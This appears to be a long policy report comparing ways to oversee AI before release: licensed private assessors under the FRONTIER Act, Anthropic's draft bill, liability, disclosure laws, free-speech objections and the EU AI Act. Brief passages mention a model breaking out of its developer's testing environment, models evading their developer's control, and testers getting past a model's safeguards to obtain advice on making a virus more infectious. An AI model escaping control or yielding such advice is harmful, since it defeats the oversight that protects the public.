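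The Maryland question comes closest to approval, because a program that failed the test could not go into use. But it was about software like the hiring tool rather than frontier models, and voters who want a product to pass a test do not necessarily want a government agency to run the test.

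## The case for licensed private assessors

Some people want outsiders to check frontier models but doubt that a government agency could keep its tests up to date. They would have private assessors examine the models, while the government decides who may be an assessor.

### The government sets the goal and assessors choose the tests

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete for customers and choose their own methods. A regulator that didn't achieve the outcomes could lose its licence.

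Suppose a government sets a maximum number of injuries per million miles for self-driving cars. One assessor might study video from the cars, another might run simulated journeys, and a third might put its own engineers in the manufacturer's offices. If cars overseen by the second assessor kept exceeding the limit, the assessor would lose its licence. Officials would not need to know in advance which method was best.

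The main argument for licensed private assessors is speed. An American agency that wants to change a rule normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them, while frontier developers release new models every few months. A rule written for chatbots might require developers to test a model's answers but not what it does when it can run programs by itself. A private assessor could add that test within weeks. Different assessors would also try different methods, so one bad method would not affect every developer.

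The argument works best for harms that are common enough to count. Road injuries would soon reveal a bad assessor of driving systems, but a frontier model that could help somebody spread a disease might do no harm for years and then contribute to thousands of deaths. The government can't wait for that result, so it has to judge the assessors' methods, which takes much of the expertise that licensing private assessors was supposed to make unnecessary.

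### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a version of this idea in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan to support the draft that preceded the bill. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

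The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
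| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and have an auditor check each year that it did |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor |

A developer must exceed both figures to enter a tier. A company that spent $30 billion but earned only $2 billion would not need a licensed assessor, although its model might be as dangerous as any other. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made a dangerous model possible with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

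The Act deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
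- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The hiring tool is outside the Act however unfairly it treats applicants.

A very large developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring people $30 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the assessor simply multiplies probability by size, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes, even if a $100 million safeguard would have halved the risk. An ethics committee reviewing an experiment would also ask whether the researchers had reduced the risk as far as they could.

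### Getting and losing a licence

The Act calls a licensed assessor an independent verification organization, or IVO. To get a licence, an applicant must show Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also submit a plan that covers:

- the tests and measurements it will use
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them
- how its methods will keep up with the technology
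- its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors

Commerce may license the applicant only if it finds every part of the plan adequate.

An IVO loses its licence if its plan turns out to be misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The last rule addresses the argument about speed, because assessors must update their tests as the technology changes to keep their licences.

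The IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified fails the risk-benefit test. It has a defence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, and perhaps to report so many that the serious ones are hard to find.

### One model from training to release

If the Act were in force and a very large developer started training a model in January, it would already have registered, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without doing so. This requirement is weaker than a permit. The company only has to pay a fee and give its address, owners and contacts, and the Act gives Commerce no grounds for refusing a complete registration.

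The developer has hired an IVO, which can demand access to its records, staff and systems. In April, engineers begin using the unfinished model to write the company's code. The IVO must also assess this internal use, and the developer sends Commerce a summary of the risks, normally every three months.

IVOs decide how often to report, but must report at least every six months. On 1 June this one sends its report to the developer and Commerce at the same time. Its testers got past the model's safeguards and obtained advice on making a virus more infectious, so the IVO recommends a stronger filter. The developer has until 15 June to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. By 1 July the developer must report to Commerce and publish a version of the assessment with sensitive details removed.

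The developer wants to release the model on 10 June, and none of these deadlines prevents that. By the time of release, the developer has to publish a report that gives the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. If the IVO decides on 22 June that the new filter is too weak, the model will already have been on sale for 12 days.

The Act does not require approval before release, so a developer can release a model even if the IVO's report on it is unfavourable. The Act does not specify when corrective action is compulsory. Commerce must write those rules, which could give the IVO's recommendations more force.

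The developer's own promises may restrain it more. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, so it could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for releasing a model with this flaw if it had promised never to do so. But it could change the framework first, as long as the new version met Commerce's minimum requirements, and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

### When Commerce can suspend a model

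If the IVO decides that the flaw poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and can also act without a referral. The risk need only be "present or impending", so an order before 10 June could stop the release. The Secretary can block the release but doesn't have to approve it, so the model goes on sale if the Secretary does nothing.

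The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable, but each renewal needs fresh findings. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can bring up to ten years in prison.

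Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The model therefore stays suspended while the two sides argue. In return, the Act bars every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government based an order like the June directive against Fable 5 on that ground, it would have to give written reasons and grant a hearing.

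### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with some penalties left blank. The bill also relies on private assessors, but gives the government less control over them and less power to stop a model.

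| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Assessors | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce |
| Frequency | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who can suspend a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |

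The draft also has a $500 million revenue test. Its lower computing threshold would cover some models that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a court could block a model only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their assessors, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

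Safety advocates objected most to the missing licence and the role of the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that assessors could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. The licence lets the government remove a bad assessor from Hadfield and Clark's market, so the draft omits a central part of an idea that an Anthropic co-founder helped to develop. The draft also falls short of the company's published policy, in which Amodei wanted governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

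To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge who owed no deference to the department or the assessor. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He thought the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law, partly because it would stop state courts from blocking models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

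Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. The company had reason to worry, since the government had already cut off one of its models that summer. But Cimino accepted that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody does. He said Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds from California law and it was probably time to reconsider them. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so this criticism applies to both bills.

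The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's reply in full but was not satisfied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and debate it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. Cimino had compared the draft with emergency powers over workplace safety, but Mowshowitz answers that courts can issue a restraining order under those powers without notice to the employer.

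Whether to suspend a model first depends on how much each day of suspension costs and how much damage it could prevent. Suppose people lose $50 million of benefits each day a harmless model is suspended, while a harmful one could cause $100 billion of damage. Suspending first is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is more than 1 in 2,000 per day. People who distrust the Commerce Secretary will still want to know who estimated that chance.

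Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws. Cimino called that part "not precise enough" and said the new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

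### Illinois and its auditors

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is not the same as approval before release, and nobody will know for some time how strict the auditors are.

IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the federal proposal as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. The FRONTIER Act includes both an audit and an assessment. If a developer promises to spend 100 hours testing whether its model helps people make weapons, an auditor checks that it did so, while an IVO has to judge whether 100 hours was enough.

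Congress could end the Illinois experiment before the first audit. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on outside assessment of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules, but a single standard would make it harder to learn whether another state's approach worked better.

### Will assessors compete to be lenient?

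Under both federal proposals, developers choose and pay their assessors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that without licences, assessors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence sets a minimum standard, but licensed assessors could still compete to be the least demanding. Similar worries apply to Europe's notified bodies and to the aircraft makers' employees who check designs for the FAA.

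The best-known warning about private assessors comes from credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay and are paid by those same borrowers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that the agency Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of them.

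Those ratings might have been honest mistakes, since many investors also misjudged the housing market. Better evidence on whether who pays affects ratings comes from the 1970s, when Moody's was already charging borrowers but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower until it also began charging borrowers in 1974, and then rose to match Moody's.

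Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that when a third credit rating agency, Fitch, won a larger share of the market, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. This is a problem for regulatory markets, which rely on competition to improve oversight. Assessors compete by giving customers what they want, and a developer may want a quick and favourable report.

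IVOs might be under more pressure than the rating agencies. If six very large developers shared four IVOs, each IVO would have one and a half clients on average, and losing one would cost it two thirds of its income. The FRONTIER Act itself doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one, although Commerce's rules on conflicts of interest might.

The threat of losing a licence is meant to counter this pressure, but disasters are too rare to be the only trigger for revoking one. Suppose a lenient IVO overlooks a flaw that has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and until something does, the IVO would look as good as a careful one. Rating agencies, by contrast, rated thousands of bonds, and defaults eventually exposed their mistakes.

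The bill lets Commerce look for bad assessments before a disaster. The department can order another assessment to check the first one's findings, and it can revoke the assessor's licence if a verified model fails the risk test, even if nobody has been hurt. An IVO also has to send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over a final version that Commerce hasn't seen, though it could still complain about an earlier draft. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were really independent.

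Another part of the bill weakens these safeguards. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. S&P, by contrast, paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings from before the crash. Some protection may be reasonable, since no insurer would readily cover an assessor against a trillion-dollar disaster, but the bill also protects an IVO that was careless.

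An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became more truthful, and their factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

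Measuring smoke a second time is easier than repeating a judgment about a frontier model. The researchers also changed several rules together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. Still, Congress could copy the arrangement and keep private assessors. Commerce would assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a levy on all developers. The FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay the cost of registration, and it allows repeat assessments, but it lets the company under examination choose its IVO.

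## The case against compulsory approval

Opponents of compulsory approval think a company should be free to release an AI system and should answer afterwards for any harm the system causes. They doubt that officials can pick out the dangerous uses in advance without holding back a far larger number of useful ones.

### Too many uses to approve

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American technology policy analysts, made the standard case in the R Street Institute's 2023 paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose form of computing, and that the United States has never had a general regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics, but regulates particular uses instead. The road safety agency can recall a car with faulty software, the FDA can act against a faulty medical device, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue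 companies that deceive their customers. Discrimination in hiring can be illegal whether a manager or a program does it, and the federal agency that enforces that law had just issued guidance on AI when they wrote.

Congress usually creates an agency to gather expertise that it lacks. One agency could gather technical knowledge of how AI works, but judging a particular use requires knowledge of the field where AI is applied. Someone who understands the risks of software in policing may know nothing about its risks in transport. Thierer and Chilson conclude that an agency responsible for every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

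That is a good argument against requiring approval for every application, but a weaker one against proposals limited to frontier models, because the agencies on Thierer and Chilson's list were not set up to check whether a model can help someone make a virus.

Requiring approval also replaces experiment with guesswork, because an approver has to predict what people will do with a general-purpose model. After release, millions of people try the model and discover uses and faults that nobody had listed. Chilson restated the case in 2026, in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, after a White House adviser suggested that advanced models should be "proven safe" like drugs. AI can match patients to clinical trials, find weaknesses in software and help doctors read scans. A slow decision on a model would delay all of these uses, whereas a slow decision on a drug delays one treatment. As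 an example of a bad guess, Chilson cites the FDA's decision to block genetic testing companies, for years, from giving customers health information from the same saliva sample that revealed their ancestry. He thinks some customers would otherwise have talked to a doctor sooner.

Experimenting is a good way to learn when mistakes are small and correctable. A developer can fix a chatbot that gives poor cooking advice, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded if the model turns out to help them make a virus.

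Daniel Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, would rather protect the likely targets of attacks than require approval. He argues that attackers already exploit insecure and unpatched software without advanced AI, and that refusing approval in the United States would not remove similar models made abroad. He wants better cybersecurity and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. CAISI would work with developers rather than rule on their products. Both measures would be useful whether or not Congress required approval, but a hospital that hasn't updated its software for five years is unlikely to catch up in the week after a model's release.

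Requiring approval before release could increase the danger from models that companies use internally. Helen Toner, interim head of the research centre CSET, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from such models. Delaying their release would make outside experts wait longer to examine them.

Some opponents of compulsory approval still want the government to have a role. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects FDA-style approval, partly because politicians could use it to punish companies they dislike. But it considers the White House's informal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 worse, because a regulator acting under a statute would have had to give public reasons and hear appeals. Cato wants Congress to create a process by law that applies only to significant risks.

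### When liability can do the job

Without compulsory approval, the law has to rely more on the threat of damages to make companies careful. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether that threat can work: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

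*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the basic argument for liability. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. The total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so its own expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that minimizes its own expected cost therefore chooses the best level of care for society, and a court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Under negligence, the more common rule, the company pays only if it took too little care, so the court also has to work out how much was enough.

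Suppose a bias check costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $20 million harm from 10% to 2%. Expected harm falls by $1.6 million, so a company that would have to pay for all of the harm runs the check. A company with only $5 million can't lose more than that, so the check reduces its expected loss by only about $400,000. It skips the check because that is less than the check costs.

Shavell's four tests lead to different conclusions for the hiring tool and the frontier model. The knowledge test favors liability for the hiring tool, because its maker knows how it works and the employer knows what the job requires, while a regulator would have to learn about thousands of jobs. A frontier developer also knows its model better than officials do, but the government has classified intelligence about attackers and weapons that no company has, so the test is inconclusive for the frontier model.

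The two cases differ more clearly in whether the developer could pay for the harm. The maker of the hiring tool could probably compensate the applicants it wronged, but no frontier developer could cover the damage from a pandemic.

Lawsuits work badly both for applicants whom software treats unfairly and for victims of attacks that use frontier models. Rejected applicants seldom learn that the software treated them unfairly. Shavell proposes higher damages for harms that companies often don't have to pay for. If a company has to pay for a harm with probability *q*, the court multiplies the damages by 1/*q*. If one wronged applicant in 20 sues and wins, each winner would receive 20 times her loss. But a court would have to guess *q*, and a small company might be unable to pay the higher damages. After an attack with a frontier model, investigators may never find out which model the attacker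 used, and a court may hold only the attacker responsible.

Administrative cost again favours liability for the hiring tool, because courts get involved only when somebody has suffered harm, while an approver examines every product. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive, but liability can still cost less than approval. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, of which 50 discriminate. Approving them all at $100,000 per tool would cost $100 million. If each of the 50 bad tools led to $1 million of compensation, the lawsuits would cost about $50 million to run. For frontier models, cost favours approval, because so few companies train them that reviewing every release would cost very little compared with a catastrophe.

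Liability therefore suits the hiring tool fairly well, except that its victims rarely sue. An agency could address that by testing tools already on sale, without requiring prior approval. The frontier model needs rules that apply before harm occurs, but it doesn't follow from Shavell's argument that the rule must be a veto. It could instead be a duty to protect the model's weights from theft. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack full information while some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay.

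### Disclosure in California and New York

The lightest alternative is to make developers publish what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law covers the hiring tool. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief of global affairs, credits California with the core disclosure rules and New York with showing that other states could adopt them.

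Publishing a framework gives outsiders something to check, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its published promises. But the developer writes the framework, so it can keep its promises by committing to a weak test and then running it.

Thierer and Chilson are sceptical of disclosure too, because food labels and privacy notices have had little effect on what consumers do. The comparison is poor for frontier models, because researchers, journalists and officials will read a safety framework even though shoppers won't.

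### A certificate that limits liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Matthew Scherer (2016) proposed making certification attractive but voluntary. An agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. If a certified system caused harm, victims would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified system caused harm, the companies that made and sold it would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of them.

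Suppose the maker of the hiring tool expects to pay $900,000 a year in damages without a certificate and $200,000 with one. It will apply if certification costs less than $700,000 a year. A company with an unusual product that the agency doesn't understand can still sell it and bear the risk, so the scheme allows the experiments that Chilson wants to protect.

An economic reason for rewarding certified companies in this way is that courts make mistakes, and unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful businesses as well as harmful ones. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that meeting safety standards set in advance should therefore reduce a company's liability, and in some situations remove it.

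Shavell points out a drawback of this reward: under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the harm its care doesn't prevent, so it does too much of the harmful activity. Suppose the certified hiring tool costs $10,000 to supply to an employer and does $5,000 of harm that no reasonable care would prevent. Its maker will still sell it to an employer who values it at $12,000, and society as a whole will lose $3,000 on the sale.

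Scherer's penalty also has little effect on a company that couldn't pay for the harm anyway, so the scheme suits the hiring tool much better than the frontier model.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a compromise between disclosure and approval. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and decide whether to go ahead.

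Congress would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. This proposal is much less strict than the licensing that OpenAI had earlier told NTIA it supported.

Other parts of the blueprint would give the test more weight. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model without a recognised safety evaluation. Developers would undergo yearly audits, and outsiders would also assess the security and internal model use of those above a set level of capability. Developers would get no blanket protection from liability for severe harm. If a developer released a model after CAISI had reported that it gave working advice on biological weapons, victims could use the report as evidence of negligence. In return, the federal law would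 override state laws on the same risks.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares OpenAI's title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) calls this "mandatory" test closer to an advisory one. She argues that publicity and liability may be enough for ordinary risks but cannot undo a catastrophe. She also warns that Congress might override the state laws years before CAISI has methods to measure some of the risks, leaving developers under neither set of rules.

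Khan objects most sharply to the deadline, because developers would get automatic permission if CAISI missed it, which is most likely when CAISI is busiest. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has one team, which needs 20 days per model. If three developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 20 and the second on day 40, so two of the models can go on sale before their tests are finished. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. With 30 extra days, the team would finish all three. Congress removed a similar automatic approval rule from American drug law in 1962.

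Khan accepts that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave out a veto, since it wanted to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the release of its AI system.

### Is approval a restraint on speech?

In the United States, the worry about censorship is also a legal objection. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication or requires people to get permission first. Somebody can sue a newspaper for libel after it prints a story, but the government can rarely stop the newspaper from printing it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Castro regards AI models as information products and wants the government to treat them the same way, by penalizing unlawful use rather than requiring permission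 before release.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, gives a fuller version of the argument based on two rights. The first is the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if Americans may receive propaganda without asking the government first, they may also receive a chatbot's answers, whether or not a human wrote them. The second is the right to editorial control, which the Court upheld in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barthold argues that a developer makes choices like a newspaper editor's when it selects training data and decides what its model will refuse.

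At least one court was not persuaded by a First Amendment defense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let the case continue, writing that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Barthold thinks the ruling was plainly wrong. The case later settled.

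In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules treated it as a kind of weapon that needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) held for a federal appeals court that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it burdened scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records, so it does not bind other judges.

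Later rulings were more favorable to the government. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that judges must also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld limits on a program that unlocked DVDs. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a court upheld a rule that sellers of automated trading advice had to register with a regulator. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from such cases that courts will accept rules aimed at how software works rather than the ideas it expresses.

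The main reply to the free-speech objection is that the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft because it might crash, even though the aircraft's drawings also express ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. On this view, a safety test of whether a model will help somebody build a weapon is a test of conduct.

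A language model acts mostly by producing text, so if an approver refuses a model because of the questions it answers, a court may decide that the rule restricts speech for its content. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. National security can meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Under that precedent, the government would have a reasonable chance of defending a refusal over advice on biological weapons. It would have much less chance of defending a refusal because a chatbot was manipulative or politically biased, so compulsory ethics certification of chatbots would be easier to challenge than approval limited to catastrophic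 risks. Requiring approval for the hiring tool would raise less difficulty, because the law already regulates how employers choose between applicants.

Mark and Scher think courts would allow an approval requirement with enough safeguards, even if models count as speech. The regulator would need clear standards and have to decide promptly, developers would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The last condition conflicts with a central aim of approval, which is to make developers prove their products are safe. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which let a model go on sale unless the government shows it is dangerous, would therefore be easier to defend than a system copied from drug approval.

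The Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or language model output is speech when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. Some opponents of approval would settle for disclosure, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws forcing AI companies to publish information may also violate the First Amendment. They describe California as an early test.

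## What happened where governments required assessment or permission

The European Union, China, India and the United States have all introduced some kind of check on the release of AI systems, but none is quite like drug approval. The EU will require most companies to assess themselves, but has postponed the start date. China examines chatbots before the public can use them. India told companies to ask for permission, then dropped the requirement after two weeks. The American scheme is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 a government order took two models off the market.

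### European makers mostly assess themselves

A company that launches the hiring tool in the EU after the AI Act's main duties begin will have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Decide whether the tool is high-risk. A system with a listed use can escape the class if it does only something minor, such as sorting files, but never if it profiles people. Ranking applicants from their personal data is profiling, so the hiring tool cannot escape.
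2. Build the tool to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions for the employer, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
3. Check the company's quality management system, the technical documentation and the design process against the Act.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark that many European products carry, and enter the tool in an EU database.
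5. Monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

National authorities can ask for the company's file, test the tool, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But no official has to read the file before the tool goes on sale, so a poor test for age bias could easily go unnoticed.

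According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment at first and relied on makers because professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, while AI posed a different kind of risk in fields such as hiring. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and most other listed uses without a new law. This resembles the gradual approach that Carpenter and Ezell recommend, except that nothing obliges the Commission to make the extension.

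Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces at a distance, are the main exception among the listed uses. Their makers need a notified body unless they fully apply official European standards that cover the requirements, in which case they may assess themselves. Delays to these standards therefore push makers of biometric systems towards outside assessment, while makers of hiring tools still assess themselves but with less guidance.

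A notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documentation. It can demand further tests, see the training data and, if nothing else will settle the matter, inspect the model itself. If it refuses a certificate, the maker can appeal but cannot lawfully sell the system. That is approval with a veto, confined to a small part of the market. (For police, immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisor does this work instead of a private notified body.)

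The EU's AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for a frontier model itself. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The Commission's strongest power is to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release.

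| System | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the maker fully applies the European standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products | Whoever assesses the product already | 2 August 2028 |
| Frontier model | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

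The requirements for hiring tools and face recognition were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments gave makers 16 more months. Makers of regulated products got another year. The Commission had proposed starting the requirements once the technical standards were ready, with a final deadline, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates that companies could plan around.

The delay also gives companies a reason to launch before the rules apply, because systems already on sale are exempt until their design changes. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 avoids work that a competitor launching in January 2028 must do before launch.

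### What an assessment would contain

The Act lists what a maker must check but gives few instructions for checking it. Floridi, Holweg, Taddeo and colleagues at the University of Oxford tried to supply those instructions in *capAI* (2022), a procedure for the Commission's first draft of the Act. It produces three documents. An internal review protocol, which the company keeps to itself, records the assessment. A summary datasheet contains the information for the EU's public database. An optional external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and the public.

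The protocol follows a system through its whole life. For the hiring tool, it might look like this:

| Stage | What the company would record |
|---|---|
| Design | What the tool is for, which values it should respect, and who answers for it |
| Development | Where the old applications used in training came from, and whether past recruiters' prejudices shaped them |
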